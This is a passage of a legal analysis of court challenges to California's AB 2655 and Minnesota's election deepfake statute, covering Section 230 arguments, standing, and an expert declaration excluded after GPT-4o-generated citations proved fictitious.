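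The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), dated 20 August, bars the attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing the law against X Corp. and Rumble, but expressly leaves the platforms' First Amendment claims undecided. Eight days later, Mendez approved an agreement, recorded in the same court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), that extends the protection to every interactive computer service, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. In return, Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert agreed to stop pursuing their constitutional claims. The agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment.

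### Whether an order to remove a post counts as liability

California argued before Mendez that Section 230 does not block a suit that seeks only a court order. On this view, a platform ordered to delete a fake pays nothing for having hosted it, so it has not been held liable for publishing it. The plaintiffs replied that most courts apply Section 230 to such suits. The wording supports them, because the main rule against *treating* a platform as the publisher is not limited to suits for money, and the preemption clause bars any inconsistent "cause of action" as well as liability. The state's reading would also have the strange result that Section 230 protected a platform from paying for a post but not from a state's order to delete it.

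The state also argued that if choosing and arranging posts is a platform's own expression, as the platforms claimed in their free speech argument, then Section 230 should not apply, because it concerns other people's content. The plaintiffs answered that this reading would nullify Section 230 and that no court in the Ninth Circuit had accepted it.

On appeal, California argues that AB 2655 does not penalize editorial choices because it leaves platforms "no editorial discretion" over fakes that meet its definition. X Corp. replies that Section 230 prevents states from taking away a publisher's choice. If California were right, a legislature could avoid Section 230 by making its command strict enough. The claim that platforms have no discretion is also doubtful, because someone at the platform would still have to decide whether a clip was parody.

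California adds that platforms need not monitor anything until a user reports it. After a report, however, they must find similar copies. In any case, X Corp. cites Ninth Circuit decisions that treat removing content as publishing whether or not the platform had to search for it.

The state has a stronger argument when it compares a platform to a bookstore, which a state can bar from knowingly selling child sexual abuse material. A distributor's liability, unlike a publisher's, has traditionally depended on what it knew, and AB 2655 also depended on what the platform knew. X Corp. points out that reckless disregard was enough under AB 2655, and that judging political speech in three days is harder than refusing contraband. Most federal appeals courts to consider the question have held that Section 230 also protects distributors, but X Corp. acknowledges that the Ninth Circuit has not decided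 it.

### The experts on whether correction works

Both sides also filed expert evidence for the First Amendment claims. The state's expert, R. Michael Alvarez, said that political deepfakes had proliferated and could influence how people vote and whether they trust the result, but conceded that their effects on trust were "understudied". Christopher Lucas, for the plaintiffs, answered that much of Alvarez's evidence came from research on written misinformation, and that studies of deepfakes find small or statistically insignificant effects compared with false text. This weakens the case for singling out deepfakes, though they may still persuade people even if they are no more persuasive than false articles.

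The plaintiffs' other expert, John Ayers, used the state's own evidence, the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, to test the claim that correction works. He checked whether AB 2655 would have covered each post and whether anyone had corrected it or disclosed that it was fake. Excluding duplicates, 94.1 percent of the posts either fell outside the law or had some form of counter-speech as of 24 April 2025. These posts accounted for 99.9 percent of engagements. For posts on X alone, the figures were 97.5 and 99.9 percent.

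These numbers are weaker evidence about Community Notes than they seem. They combine posts that needed no correction with posts that received one, and "counter-speech" includes the poster's own disclosure, fact-checks, answers from Grok and ordinary user comments, so a single reply saying the voice was AI might have been enough to count Musk's post as corrected. The count also records what was attached to a post by April 2025, so it doesn't show whether a correction arrived before most people had seen the fake or whether it changed what they believed. A database of known deepfakes is also likely to miss undetected ones, which nobody can correct.

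One of the plaintiffs' examples is closer to Musk's case. In 2023, a presenter reposted an AI video of Biden announcing a third world war, without the warning its creator had included. A Community Note on the repost pointed out the omission, so the system can restore a missing label.

Ayers also argued that deletion prevents the public from discussing and debunking a fake. The state replied that officials could hardly find and answer every fake. The plaintiffs said the state had not tried, although the governor, attorney general and secretary of state all had X accounts. Newsom had used his to attack the Harris video within two days. Mendez did not have to weigh these arguments for AB 2655, because Section 230 was enough to decide the case.

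### The appeal

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025 (No. 25-6138). MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the state's arguments to the court in January 2026. X Corp. and the other plaintiffs responded on 11 March.

Outside groups that filed briefs supporting them that month included NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association; the libertarian Cato Institute (2026); and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026). FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) also asked the court to uphold the judgment. The Liberty Justice Center (2026) cited Community Notes as a less restrictive alternative. WLF's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that relied on Section 230, with the First Amendment as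 a fallback argument.

Even if the state wins on Section 230, the law could still be struck down. The agreement not to enforce it would end, but the constitutional claims would return, and California has already conceded that strict scrutiny applies. AB 2839 failed that test before the same judge. Alliance Defending Freedom has asked the Ninth Circuit to rule on the First Amendment now, and X Corp. supports the request but does not itself argue the First Amendment issue.

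In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided a separate case about Meta that would raise platforms' legal costs if AB 2655 were revived. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports the court's view that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not immunity from a lawsuit, so a platform that loses a Section 230 argument early in a case cannot appeal immediately. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticizes the decision for the Electronic Frontier Foundation because it makes early dismissal harder. The ruling does not decide whether AB 2655 is valid, but if the law returned, a platform that refused to delete a parody might have to defend that choice through a whole trial before a higher court considered Section 230.

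## The Minnesota law, the expert's invented citations and the question of who may sue

Minnesota had already made some election deepfakes a crime when Musk reposted the Harris video. Its legislature passed Minnesota Statutes section 609.771 in May 2023 and amended it in 2024. People who break the law can go to jail, whereas California had relied on civil lawsuits. Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had reshared Musk's unlabeled post. The courts refused to block it but did not decide whether it violates the right to free speech.

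### What the law makes a crime

Minnesota's statute *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* currently defines a deepfake as a recording or image "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows someone saying or doing something they did not. Making it must also have depended substantially on technical means rather than on another person's skill at impersonation. An impressionist could therefore have read Kohls's script in Harris's voice without breaking this law.

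The Minnesota law makes it a crime to share a deepfake, or agree to share one, without the consent of the person it depicts. The sharer must know that it is a deepfake or recklessly disregard whether it is, and must intend "to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election". AB 2839 did not require such intent, but the requirement excludes less satire than it seems to, because most political satire published during a campaign is meant to influence voters.

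The Minnesota law exempts only broadcasters and cable systems that federal law compels to carry a candidate's material. It does not mention parody or prescribe a label that would make a deepfake lawful.

A first offense normally carries up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The maximum rises to 364 days if the offender intended to cause violence, and to five years for a repeat offense within five years. Kohls's lawyers give the five-year figure in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) without saying it applies only to repeat offenders. Prosecutors, the depicted person and candidates the deepfake is likely to injure can also ask a court to stop someone from sharing it.

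The 2024 amendment requires candidates for state or local office who are convicted to forfeit the nomination or office, and it bars anyone convicted from appointment to a range of public offices. Stangl's (2024) summary for the state senate, *S.F. No. 3550*, gave 1 July 2024 as the proposed start date for the forfeiture. Franson therefore had more to lose than Kohls, who did not hold office.

### Whether the posts fell within the law's time limits

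The original 2023 version of Minnesota's law, *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election*, applied "within 90 days before an election". The posts came 12 days too early to fall within that period for the general election, but they were within it for Minnesota's primary on 13 August, which was 18 days away. Harris was not on the primary ballot, but the law did not require a deepfake to concern a candidate in that election, so a prosecutor could have relied on the primary.

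The amended law was in force by 26 July. Its only 90-day window is the one before "a political party nominating convention". The Democratic National Convention opened on 19 August, 24 days after the posts, so the posts fell within the window if a national convention counts. The text does not limit the window to conventions held in Minnesota.

The amended law also applies after absentee voting has started for a primary or general election. Absentee voting for the August primary began on 28 June, so the posts fell within that period as well, though the same doubt arises because Harris was not on the ballot. Absentee voting for the general election did not begin until 20 September.

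The amendment removed the general 90-day window, so the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, was only partly right when it later described the amendment as expanding the periods the law covered. A deepfake shared in early September 2024, after the conventions and before absentee voting, would have been a crime under the 2023 text but generally not under the amended one.

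Timing would therefore have been little obstacle to a prosecution over either post. Harris had not consented, and Kohls knew the voice was synthetic. The difficult question, as with X's rule and the California laws, was whether a reasonable person would have believed the clip was real.

### How the label decided who could sue

On 27 September 2024, ten days after Newsom signed the California laws, Kohls and Franson sued Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, and Chad Larson, the attorney for Douglas County. They asked for a preliminary injunction two weeks later, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

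A person who sues in federal court must have standing, meaning a real or imminent injury caused by what they challenge. Under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision, people who fear prosecution for their speech can sue before being arrested if the law "arguably" prohibits what they intend to say and there is a credible threat of enforcement.

To sue, Kohls needed to show that the law might treat his video as a convincing fake, although he had always maintained that it was obviously a parody. The state, which was defending a ban on convincing fakes, argued that the video was obviously a parody, according to the law professor Goldman in *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota's Anti-"Deepfakes" Law*. Kohls could properly make his argument because *Driehaus* does not require plaintiffs to admit that they would break the law they are challenging.

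Judge Laura Provinzino of the federal district court in Minnesota ruled on 10 January 2025 that Kohls had no standing because his video was not a deepfake under the statute. Kohls had put "PARODY" in the title, and the video's YouTube page carried a notice about edited or digitally generated content. She concluded that no reasonable person would take the video for Harris's real speech.

Franson had shared Musk's copy, which had neither the label nor the notice. Provinzino held that the law arguably prohibited Franson's post, so Franson could sue. The Eighth Circuit agreed with Provinzino about both plaintiffs on 9 February 2026, in an opinion by Chief Judge Steven Colloton. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* excerpts the opinion at length.

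On this reading, the law clearly allowed the ad with the label, but posting it without the label, as Musk did, might have been a crime. Under AB 2839, by contrast, Kohls's caption would hardly have helped him.

Kohls's lawyers objected that the courts had invented an exemption. They argued that the statute's definition depends on how "realistic" a video is, and that the word "PARODY" appeared only in the title. But the definition also depends on what a reasonable person would believe, and a reasonable person can be expected to read a title. The courts' interpretation seems sensible for a viewer who sees the video on Kohls's own page, but it offers less protection once somebody copies the clip elsewhere.

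The lawyers had a better argument about the test for standing. Colloton wrote that the law "arguably" prohibited Franson's post, but that Kohls's videos "are not deep fakes under the statute". The petition argues that he held Kohls to a stricter standard than *Driehaus* allows. It traces this standard to a divided Eighth Circuit panel in 2022 and lists six other federal appeals courts that ask only whether a law arguably applies. Provinzino had written in December 2025 that it was "not entirely clear" which test her circuit used.

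Even under the lenient test, Kohls would have had to argue plausibly that viewers could believe a video titled "PARODY". His lawyers pointed out that Newsom, Senator Klobuchar and fact-checkers had called the video deceptive. But much of that criticism was about Musk's post rather than Kohls's, and his lawyers wrote on their own case page that Newsom objected to "Elon Musk's posting of the video".

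Kohls also argued that the law harmed him by discouraging others from sharing his work, which would cost him advertising income. The Eighth Circuit rejected this argument for lack of evidence. Users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and Kohls had not shown that anyone had refrained from sharing his work because of Minnesota's law or that he had lost money. The court said he could still offer more evidence of standing as the case continued.

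Goldman thought the district court's ruling was "nominally good news for Kohls", since a judge had declared his videos legal. That protection is limited because the ruling came at a preliminary stage and Minnesota's courts have the final word on what a Minnesota statute means. They could decide that a label in the title is not enough.

Goldman also warned that the ruling turned the statute into a labeling mandate, under which any fake is legal if it carries the word "parody". He probably overstates the effect, because both courts were considering real parodies, and a reasonable person might still believe a serious, convincing fake with the word in its title. But he is right that the ruling gives satirists a strong reason to label their work. That raises the same compelled speech problem that defeated California's label rule, and neither court in Minnesota addressed that problem.

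### Why Franson still lost

Franson had standing to sue, but to get a preliminary injunction she also had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not repair. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2025) found that she had not, because she sued sixteen months after the law was passed and a long delay suggests that the harm is not urgent. According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), the Eighth Circuit agreed that her delay undercut the "sense of urgency" such a request normally involves.

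Franson had voted for the law, so she could hardly claim not to have known about it. She argued instead that the 2024 amendment gave her a new reason to sue, and that there were no federal elections in 2023 about which she wanted to share deepfakes. Colloton replied that there were state and local elections that year. Franson had said that she regularly shared altered videos of "real politicians", without limiting this to federal campaigns, and the district court had found that she shared arguably prohibited material as early as 2021.

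Colloton reasoned that the amendment "altered only the timing and penalty provisions" and left the basic ban unchanged. But it also changed what a prosecutor must prove about the sharer's knowledge. The 2023 version covered people who "reasonably should know" that something was a deepfake, while the current one requires actual knowledge or reckless disregard. Colloton's error does not help Franson, because the change narrowed the law. Franson's point about the penalty is stronger. Before July 2024, she risked a fine or a short jail sentence for a first conviction. Afterwards she could also lose her seat, and she sued within three months.

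Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Opening Brief of Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson* (2025) also argued that delay should matter only when it is too late to restore the earlier situation. It cited Eighth Circuit precedent for this, along with the rule that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury. If a law restricts speech every election season, a late injunction still protects the next season's speech. The court treated delay as a reason to deny temporary relief but left open whether Franson might win a permanent injunction later.

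The appeal then took a year. While it was pending, the two sides agreed to pause the district court case. The plaintiffs' lawyer told the appeals judges that they wanted "guidance" on the constitutional questions. Colloton answered that the court does not "dispense guidance" on matters it does not need to decide, and said the case could probably have neared a final ruling in the meantime.

The plaintiffs asked the full Eighth Circuit on 9 March 2026 to rehear the appeal, and it refused. No court in the case has ruled on whether Minnesota's law is constitutional. Provinzino wrote in January 2025 that a decision on Franson's claims "will eventually be made", and the law remains enforceable until then. In her order, she mentioned the California injunction Kohls had won three months earlier but, as Goldman noted, did not discuss the reasoning behind it.

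### The expert's invented citations

When the state opposed the injunction in the autumn of 2024, it filed sworn declarations from two professors who study misinformation. Jeff Hancock directs the Social Media Lab at Stanford University, and Jevin West directs a research center on misinformation at the University of Washington. Both described the dangers of deepfakes and concluded that replying to them with more speech was not enough. The state needed this evidence because Mendez had just cited counter-speech as a reason for blocking AB 2839.

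Hancock had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to help draft his declaration. Such models produce text that resembles their training data, so they can generate a reference with a plausible title, authors and journal for an article that does not exist. GPT-4o gave Hancock false references, and he did not check them before signing the declaration under penalty of perjury.

The plaintiffs' lawyers discovered that one of the cited journal articles did not exist. In November they asked Provinzino to exclude Hancock's declaration, arguing that it appeared to be the work of an AI model, which cannot be an expert witness. Ellison's office contacted Hancock after reading their motion. He admitted that two of the cited articles were fictitious and that he had named the wrong authors for a third.

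Hancock explained in detail how he had drafted the document and said he stood by all of its substantive claims, including those that cited the false references. He normally used reference software to check the citations in his academic articles, but he had not done so this time. Ellison's office apologized in court and said it had not known about the errors.

The state asked to file a corrected version, although the deadline had passed. The plaintiffs opposed this on 4 December, arguing that Hancock's failure to notice invented sources cast doubt on the whole declaration, not just on the footnotes. Provinzino heard the dispute and the injunction request on 17 December.

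The judge excluded Hancock's declaration on 10 January 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*. She accepted that he had made an honest mistake and called his explanation plausible, but said that his use of false citations "shatters his credibility with this Court". She reasoned that a declaration under penalty of perjury should receive more care than an academic article, and that Hancock had given his less. Since she would not consider his testimony, she had no reason to consider a corrected version.

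Provinzino criticized Hancock for not checking the AI's output, but she did not object to using AI for research, which she thought could improve legal practice. She reminded the state's lawyers that federal rules make them personally responsible for a reasonable inquiry into what they file. That inquiry, she suggested, "may now require attorneys to ask their witnesses whether they have used AI" and how they verified anything it generated.

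Provinzino admitted the declaration of the state's other expert, West, as general background on deepfakes and the limits of counter-speech. The plaintiffs had said it contradicted a 2020 book in which he argued that regulating misinformation conflicts with the First Amendment. Provinzino found that they had quoted the book selectively, because the same paragraph went on to say that a democracy's need for reliable information could justify regulating social media.

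The Hancock episode embarrassed the state but did not affect the result, since Provinzino denied the injunction the same day on other grounds. Goldman suggested that the state's reliance on an expert who used AI might justify more skepticism about its "anti-AI motives". That does not follow, because Minnesota's law punishes people who share convincing fakes of candidates to affect elections, and someone can support that law and still use a chatbot to draft a document.

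### X's separate lawsuit

X Corp. sued Ellison on 23 April 2025. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025) lists the case as also assigned to Provinzino. According to Fortune, the company argued that the law violated the First and Fourteenth Amendments and would criminalize harmless election speech, including humor. The company also relied on Section 230, the federal law protecting platforms, under which a court would strike down California's AB 2655 that August.

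Provinzino paused X Corp.'s constitutional claims because Kohls and Franson's appeal already raised the free speech questions, but she let the Section 230 claim go ahead. internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) says she invited both sides to seek a ruling on the written pleadings alone. X Corp. did so in August.

On 2 December she refused to rule for X Corp. because the company had not shown that it was likely to break the law, and so had not shown standing. She did not decide whether Section 230 overrides the law, although MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* says she "threw out" the Section 230 claim.

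Goldman's *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* quotes Provinzino's reasons. X Corp. had not shown that it ever received a report of a particular deepfake, so she could not find that it distributed any knowingly or recklessly. It also had not shown any intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. The company said it left corrections to users through Community Notes and replies, and Provinzino concluded that it was "agnostic about a user's motivation". Its lawyer conceded at the hearing that the pleadings did not show the necessary intent.

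X Corp. also could not rely on the ban on agreements to share deepfakes. Its terms of service are a contract with every user, but Provinzino found nothing in them to suggest that either side entered into the contract to share deepfakes.

X Corp. had no difficulty establishing standing in California, because AB 2655 placed duties directly on large platforms, whatever their intentions. Minnesota's law is aimed at people who share deepfakes for a political purpose. That describes Musk, who reposted the video, much better than it describes X Corp., which hosted it. But Musk did not sue in his own name, and X Corp. could not establish standing merely by describing what its users did.

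X Corp. then filed an amended complaint. In September 2026 Ellison asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the company still had not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. The district court has been holding Kohls and Franson's case for possible coordination with X Corp.'s. No news outlet appears to have reported a ruling on Ellison's request by early December.
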